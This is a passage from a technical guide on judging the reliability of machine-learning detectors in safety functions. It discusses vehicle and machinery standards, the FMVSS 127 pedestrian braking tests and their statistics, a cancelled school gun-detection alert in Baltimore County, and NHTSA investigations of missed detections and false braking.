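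For road vehicles, ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) does not prohibit a learned detection from triggering an alert alone, but the burden of proof is heavy because a trained network is hard to fit into the standard's rules. The standard grades each safety function by the severity of the possible harm, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it. The grade sets how rigorously developers must build and test the function. If a less rigorously developed component could interfere with a safety function, developers must rule out that interference or bring the component up to the same level.

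ISO 26262 also leaves out much of the problem, because it deals with malfunctions. A detector that misses a half-hidden child may be working as its developers built it. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of failure. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes a draft of the standard, which requires developers to test known conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and search for unknown ones. They must then change the system or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard does not set a universal limit on the miss rate.

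ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI components in road vehicles, so the existing standards presumably do not ban those components from safety work. None of the three ISO documents has a legal date of application, since each becomes binding only through a contract or law that refers to it.

The EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers forklifts and excavators but generally excludes road cars. It permits machine learning in safety functions, but the manufacturer must have an independent body assess any safety component that uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the regulation also requires records of safety-related decisions and a way to correct the machine at any time.

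It is debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a detector whose weights stay fixed after training, so a manufacturer should settle this with an assessment body before choosing a design. Either way, the regulation does not require a geometric check beside every detector, so the engineer still has to justify the design choice with evidence.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

The usual independent check on a call to armed police is a person looking at the image. At a Maryland school on 20 October 2025, that check was correct, but police still held a student at gunpoint.

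According to a student's account in The Baltimore Banner, he ate a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School after football practice and put the empty bag in his pocket. Minutes later, officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. The school system's Omnilert gun-detection software had reported a weapon. Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* reports that the company blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way he held it.

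Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two school safety managers and a police department employee review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer |

According to ABC 17 News, a school spokesperson said the principal had not realised that the reviewers had cancelled the alert. The school's officer then called local police. The police department said its officers were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that the footage showed officers doubting the alert, but only after they had confronted the student.

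The review failed because people could act without it. Other administrators and staff received the same alerts and cancellations, which the school system says it sends only for awareness. Any of them could therefore report a false detection to the police, and a cancellation could prevent this only if they all read it in time.

The Baltimore Banner reported that the school system planned to retrain staff. Training may help, but it would be safer to show the alert only to the reviewers until they confirm it. If other staff must see it at once, the school's officer should have to call the reviewers before calling for armed help. The Kenwood review took no more than two minutes. That delay matters in a real attack, but it is short compared with the 11 minutes the cancelled alert kept circulating.

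This separation is essential because the camera network is so large. Omnilert analyses footage from more than 7,000 cameras in the district. If each camera raised one false alarm per 10,000 hours, the limit in the specimen braking requirement, the district would have about 17 false alarms a day. If reviewers wrongly confirmed one in 1,000 of these, police would still go to about six harmless scenes a year. Hoodline (2025) reports another false alarm from the same software the following month, at Parkville High School.

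### Decision table

The table applies the specimen limits to braking. The limits for other alerts depend on the site, and the operator should set them before testing. For every row, testers must report misses of partly hidden people separately.

| Alert | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | May the detector act alone? | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on a display | No reminder; serious if the operator has stopped looking | A glance | Yes | A trial showing that operators still look for themselves |
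| Audible warning | As above | Distraction, and slower responses to later warnings | Yes, as an addition to normal care | The same trial, plus the share of warnings in daily use that are real |
| Hard braking with an attentive driver | The driver may still brake if there is time | A rear-end collision that the driver cannot prevent | Yes, within the tested speeds and conditions | At least 300 encounters without a miss in each group, and 30,000 hours without a false alarm |
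| Hard braking without a driver | Nobody else can prevent the collision | A rear-end collision | It may brake, but must not be the only channel able to do so | The same tests, plus the rate at which both channels miss together |
| Machine stop in addition to a guard | The guard still protects people | Lost work; operators may disable the system | Yes | A site trial of false stops, and proof that the detector cannot disable the guard |
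| Machine stop in place of a guard | A crushing injury or death | Lost work | No; keep the guard or add a proven presence sensor | Evidence that the replacement protects at least as well, and any independent assessment the law requires |
| Call to armed police | Help arrives later | Police may injure or kill an innocent person | No; a trained person must confirm the image | Drills showing that unconfirmed and cancelled alerts cannot reach the police by another route |

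## Reading official tests and field records

Few buyers can collect the evidence that the decision table requires. For a finished car or truck, they usually have to rely on official track tests, crash statistics and government defect investigations. None of these measures how often a system misses a half-hidden child, but a reader can work out which conditions each one covers and how high the miss rate could still be, given its results.

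### The US braking standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA issued in May 2024, will require collision warnings and automatic emergency braking on nearly all new cars and light trucks in the United States. The government's online text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, lists these pedestrian tests:

| Dummy | Movement | Car's speed | Light |
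|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Crosses from the right at 5 km/h, towards the right-hand quarter of the car's front | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Adult | Crosses from the right at 5 km/h, towards the middle of the car's front | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult | Crosses from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child | Crosses from the right at 5 km/h, from behind two parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |
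| Adult | Stands with its back to the car | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult | Walks away from the car at 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |

The tester can choose any speed in the range and repeats the dark tests with low and high beams. A car passes a run if it warns the driver and brakes without touching the dummy.

The test conditions are favourable. The road is dry and has good grip, the sensors are clean, and there is no rain or fog. In daytime tests, the car does not drive towards a low sun. Apart from the two parked cars in the child test, nothing else stands within 7.4 m of the car's path.

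The standard includes tests with a hidden child and tests with a running adult, but none with a hidden person who is running. The hidden-child tests are done only in daylight. A car could therefore pass every test and still be unproven in the situation the specimen requirement describes.

### How much time the hidden-child test allows

The parked cars stand at least 2.2 m from the centre line of the test car's path, and the child dummy heads for the middle of the car's front. At 5 km/h, the dummy takes 1.58 seconds to cover that distance. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 13 m to stop if it brakes at 0.9 g (8.8 m/s²) and takes 0.3 seconds to reach that rate. Without braking, it would cover those 13 m in 0.93 seconds, so the system has about 0.65 seconds to detect the dummy and begin braking. The car can see the dummy slightly earlier, past the front of the parked cars, but this adds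 less than a tenth of a second.

If the dummy moved at 8 km/h, like the child in the specimen requirement, only 0.06 seconds would remain. So a system that takes 0.6 seconds to start braking could pass the official test but react far too late for a running child.

The braking figures come from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association that challenged the test in 2024. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) describes the dispute. Under the original wording, a car 1.57 m wide had 0.35 seconds to react, or 0.15 seconds in the worst case permitted by the test's tolerances. The Alliance said that no system could respond in 0.15 seconds. NHTSA confirmed the error and moved the parked cars further from the test car's path. By the calculation above, the same car now has at least 0.54 seconds.

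According to the Alliance, the moment when three cars began to brake varied by at least 0.15 seconds in NHTSA's tests between 16 and 40 km/h, which is more than half of the 0.25 seconds in the specimen requirement.

### How many runs a pass rests on

Under FMVSS 127, a car must avoid contact in every run that NHTSA makes, so a single collision means it fails. The standard does not set the number of runs. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA tests some of them.

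Carmakers asked for a rule that would accept five passes in seven runs, like the one in NHTSA's consumer rating programme. NHTSA refused. It argued that an older brake standard allows repeats because human test drivers vary, whereas no human operates the brakes in these tests. The Alliance also objected that the agency could keep testing a car until it failed once.

Both sides have a point. The carmakers' rule would pass a car that hit the dummy in two runs out of seven. But no real system has a miss rate of zero, and a car that fails 1 run in 1,000 on average has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 runs. Manufacturers would know what miss rate they must achieve if the test set a fixed number of runs and a fixed number of permitted misses, as in the earlier sample-size table.

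Europe has a consumer rating and a legal minimum, UN Regulation 152. The regulation tests braking for a child dummy that crosses in plain view at 5 km/h, but includes no hidden or running pedestrian. At 60 km/h, the highest test speed, a car can pass even if it hits the dummy at reduced speed. For each combination of speed and load, the tester makes two runs and may add a third if the car fails one. The car needs two passes, and failures must not exceed 10 per cent of all its pedestrian runs.

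Euro NCAP, a consumer testing body, awards star ratings that have no legal force. Its tests include a child who emerges from behind parked cars and an adult who runs across from the far side. In the protocols it used until 2025, the child moved at 5 km/h and the adult at 8 km/h, the same speeds as in the US standard. Euro NCAP generally ran each test speed once and gave partial points if the car slowed without stopping. These points counted toward an overall rating, so a car could earn five stars without avoiding the hidden child at every speed. Euro NCAP introduced new protocols in 2026, so buyers need to know which year's rules a rating follows.

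The next table shows how unreliable a system can be and still pass under such rules. The second column gives the 95 per cent upper limit on the miss rate, given the worst result that still passes. The other columns give the chance that a poor system passes. All the figures assume independent runs at one speed.

| Rule | Miss rate still possible | Chance of passing with a 10% miss rate | Chance of passing with a 30% miss rate |
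|---|---|---|---|
| One run, no misses | 95% | 90% | 70% |
| Two passes in at most three runs | 86% | 97% | 78% |
| Five passes in seven runs | 66% | 97% | 65% |
| Seven passes in seven runs | 35% | 48% | 8% |

Even after seven runs without a miss, the true miss rate could still be one in three. Official tests can expose a system that fails regularly, but none of these rules requires nearly enough runs to support a miss rate as low as 1 in 100, which takes about 300 runs without a miss. Testers vary the speed, so a car that passes at every speed has more evidence behind it than one row of the table shows. But the runs use the same dummy and parked cars, so they are not fully independent.

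NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* reports that 102 models from the 2027 model year met the agency's new criteria. Those criteria cover how badly the front of a car injures a person it hits, so meeting them is not evidence that the car would detect a pedestrian or brake.

### The tests for needless braking

FMVSS 127 includes two false-activation tests, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In the first, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover trenches during roadworks. In the second, it drives between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. The tester runs each test both with and without pressing the brake pedal. The system fails if its own braking adds 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) or more, so it can brake gently when it doesn't need to and still pass.

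These tests check for two known faults and cannot establish a false-alarm rate. Supporting a claim that a system meets the example limit of one needless braking in 10,000 hours would take 30,000 hours of testing. Each approach lasts about five seconds, so that would require 21.6 million approaches.

In its 2024 response to the carmakers, NHTSA acknowledged that it had too little data to estimate how often false braking happens, and it assumed the rate would stay the same as in existing cars. Toyota and Volkswagen argued that cars would have to brake earlier to avoid all contact, which would cause more needless braking. They asked the agency to permit contact at up to 10 km/h.

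The agency replied that the carmakers had supplied no data to show such an increase. It calculated that allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would cause an extra 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, 3 serious injuries and 1 death a year. It also said it could deal with false braking through defect investigations and recalls. The calculated harm is a good reason to forbid contact, but the carmakers' concern is unresolved because nobody has measured how many rear-end collisions the stricter rule would cause. Carmakers are in the best position to measure this, since they could record every automatic braking in their customers' cars.

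### The proposal to delay the standard

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. The main reason, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is that cars from the 2025 model year had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light during preliminary tests. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected".

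The two-year extension is still a proposal. The agency's announcement describes what "would" change and invites comments for 60 days after official publication, although its headline says "extends" and FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports the extension as already done. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 1 December. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, published by the law firm Nelson Mullins before the announcement, explains that the 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts a change.

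The agency also fears that some cars could become illegal to sell. In a notice quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*, it says manufacturers make engineering decisions years before a sale and might be unable to certify their cars in time. The Alliance sued in early 2025 to block the standard, calling it practically impossible to meet with available technology, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The case is still pending.

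Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group notes that the 2024 rule already gave the industry more than five years and that about 90 per cent of new cars have some form of automatic braking. It finds it odd that the government wants to bring in driverless cars faster, which use the same kind of braking, while giving ordinary cars more time. It also opposes any weakening of the tests.

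The number of cars with automatic braking does not show that they can pass official tests. NHTSA's evidence is also hard to judge, because its announcement omits the number of cars, runs and collisions. In 2024 the agency had relied on rapid progress in a test in which cars approached a stationary car at 70 km/h. The share of models that avoided every collision rose from 10 to 56 per cent in one year. This progress is compatible with poor results now, because braking for a large car ahead is easier than braking for a person in the dark.

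NHTSA earlier estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. If each year's new cars provide one year's worth of that benefit over their lifetime, a two-year delay could lead to about 720 more deaths. The number would be smaller if many cars met the standard before the law required it.

The proposal would also add procedures for checking whether a system detects its own malfunctions. FMVSS 127 already requires a warning when something blocks a sensor badly enough to reduce performance. But NHTSA said in 2024 that malfunction tests typically involve an obvious fault, such as disconnecting the power. Disconnecting a camera would not show whether the system detects mud covering half of the lens.

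### Reflective clothing and dark roads

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published a test of three 2023 car models in January 2025. The institute drove each car towards a crossing adult dummy at 25 mph (40 km/h), in the dark and under two levels of street lighting. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket or reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing.

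| Car | Result |
|---|---|
| Subaru Forester | Avoided the dummy in all but one run |
| Honda CR-V | Hit the dummy in 84% of runs |
| Mazda CX-5 | Hit the dummy in 88% of runs |

Clothing that makes a person easier for drivers to see did not reliably help the Honda and the Mazda, and in some conditions they slowed less when the person wore it. SMIRK had a similar weakness with the construction worker. The test covered only three cars, so it cannot show how common the problem is. But two family cars on sale at the same time differed greatly, so a buyer needs results for the exact model.

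Crash records show whether such differences matter on real roads. In a 2022 study, IIHS compared the police-reported crashes of cars with and without pedestrian braking. Cars with the system had 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes overall. The effect depended strongly on light:

| Light | Change in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% lower |
| Dawn, dusk or night with street lighting | 33% lower |
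| Dark without street lighting | No detectable difference |

The study also found no benefit on roads with speed limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, or when the car was turning. The benefit on lit roads at night was about as large as in daylight, so AutoVision News' *NHTSA Finalizes AEB Ruling With New Requirements for Speed & Nighttime Detection* is too broad in saying that the study found the systems ineffective at night or on poorly lit roads.

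This study is some of the strongest public evidence that automatic braking prevents pedestrian crashes, because it compares similar cars in ordinary use. It does not give a miss rate, since a 32 per cent reduction could mean the system never responded in two thirds of the dangerous encounters, or that it responded in all of them but often too late. The study covers cars from before 2022 and doesn't give separate results for people who came out from behind parked vehicles and people in plain view.

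### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and accelerates using cameras, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded an investigation of how the system behaves in glare, dust and other conditions that reduce visibility. The new stage, an engineering analysis, is normally the last before the agency decides whether to seek a recall. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and followed nine crashes, one of them fatal.

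The investigation covers the software that should detect when camera visibility is too poor. NHTSA is concerned that this software warned drivers too late or not at all, and that in some crashes the system lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency also said there may be more incidents than those it knows about.

This is the silent failure described at the start. The driver is the only backup, and a warning one second before impact comes too late for a typical driver. A self-check of this kind needs its own miss rate, based on how often visibility was too poor for the detector and how often the software detected this in time.

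On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed-off stretch of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving switched on. Digital Trends still treated the investigation as open, and investigators have not confirmed that the system was active, so it is unclear whether the crash belongs in a count of the system's failures.

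### Investigations of false braking

NHTSA also investigates the opposite error, braking when nothing is in the way. In February 2022 it opened an investigation of about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints of such sudden braking in nine months. The count had more than doubled to 758 by early May, probably because the news prompted more owners to report incidents.

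An investigation of Freightliner trucks began in May 2023 with 18 complaints. Land Line reports that in some cases the truck stopped completely in its lane with no obstacle ahead. The investigation was still active in November 2026. In comments on a separate proposal to require automatic braking on heavy trucks, drivers described false braking caused by the shadow of a bridge or by guardrails on a bend.

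Dividing these numbers by the number of vehicles gives a misleading comparison. The Freightliner investigation covered roughly 250,000 trucks, so there were 0.07 complaints per 1,000 trucks, compared with 1.8 per 1,000 Teslas, or 25 times as many. But a car owner may complain to the government, while an employed truck driver may only tell a manager. A long-distance truck also travels much farther in a year than most private cars, so equal complaints per vehicle would not mean equal rates of false braking per mile.

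The visibility and false-braking investigations should be read together, because a recall that changes the confidence threshold to fix one problem may worsen the other. A regulator should ask for the rates of missed detections and false braking before and after the change.

### Why a count is not a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of encounters as well as the number of failures, and public investigations rarely include the number of encounters. Nine crashes would be alarming if the cars had met 1,000 hazards in poor visibility, but far less so if they had met 10 million. The size of the fleet doesn't show how many encounters there were, because some owners never use the system and others use it daily in fog or low sun.

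Most failures also leave no public record, because the driver may brake in time or the other vehicle may move away. If 1 miss in 100 ends in a crash, and half of those crashes reach the regulator, nine reported crashes would mean about 1,800 misses. If 1 miss in 10,000 ends in a crash, the estimate would be about 180,000. Both crash rates are plausible for a system with a supervising driver, yet the estimates differ by a factor of 100.

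A low crash count can also reflect attentive drivers. If two systems miss objects equally often but one keeps its drivers more alert, that one will have fewer crashes. Fewer crashes are good for safety, but here they aren't evidence of a better detector, and the difference would disappear in a driverless version.

Software changes also make crash rates harder to estimate. If nine crashes are spread across five versions, no version has enough crashes to estimate a rate, and the version now on sale may have none simply because it is new.

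An investigator can establish how a system failed from a single well-recorded crash. The Tempe crash exposed faults in the tracking software, and the Santa Monica collision raised the question of how fast a car should pass hidden children. But investigators need records of ordinary driving to estimate how often a system fails.

Manufacturers can collect field data on automatic braking. In its dispute with NHTSA, Volkswagen used data from more than 30,000 cars in Europe that had made over 12 million trips. The cars met UN Regulation 152, which lets drivers switch automatic braking off, and drivers did so on fewer than 0.005 per cent of trips. This is a proper rate because the number of trips is known, but it can miss false braking that drivers tolerate without switching the system off. A company that can count how often drivers switch the system off can also count how often the car brakes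 by itself and save what the cameras recorded just before.

### What a reliability statement should disclose

A claim such as "detects pedestrians with 99 per cent accuracy" is useless without the conditions behind it. A manufacturer's statement should give at least the following:

- **Version:** the software version, camera, processor and confidence threshold, and which later updates the results still cover.
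- **Function:** what the system does by itself, at which speeds, and what it leaves to the driver or operator.
- **Deadline:** the moment at which timing starts, including the occlusion level, and the longest delay that counts as a success.
- **Encounters and misses:** both numbers, with the upper 95 per cent limit, for each combination of occlusion level, speed, distance and light. Hidden people who run need their own row.
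- **People tested:** their heights, clothing and poses, including children, wheelchair users and workers in reflective clothes.
- **Repeated and excluded runs:** how many there were and the reason for each.
- **Needless activations:** the number, the hours of operation, and the weakest braking that counts.
- **Independence:** who chose the test conditions and ran the tests, and whether the developers had already used the same data.
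- **Backup:** which sensors can trigger the response without the learned detector, and how often both channels miss together.
- **Poor visibility:** how the system recognises a blocked or dazzled sensor, how early it warns, how often it fails to notice, and how many hours it spends switched off.
- **Field record:** hours of use, automatic activations, crashes and near misses for each software version, with the method used to find near misses that nobody reported.
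- **Open problems:** current investigations, recalls and known situations in which the system fails.
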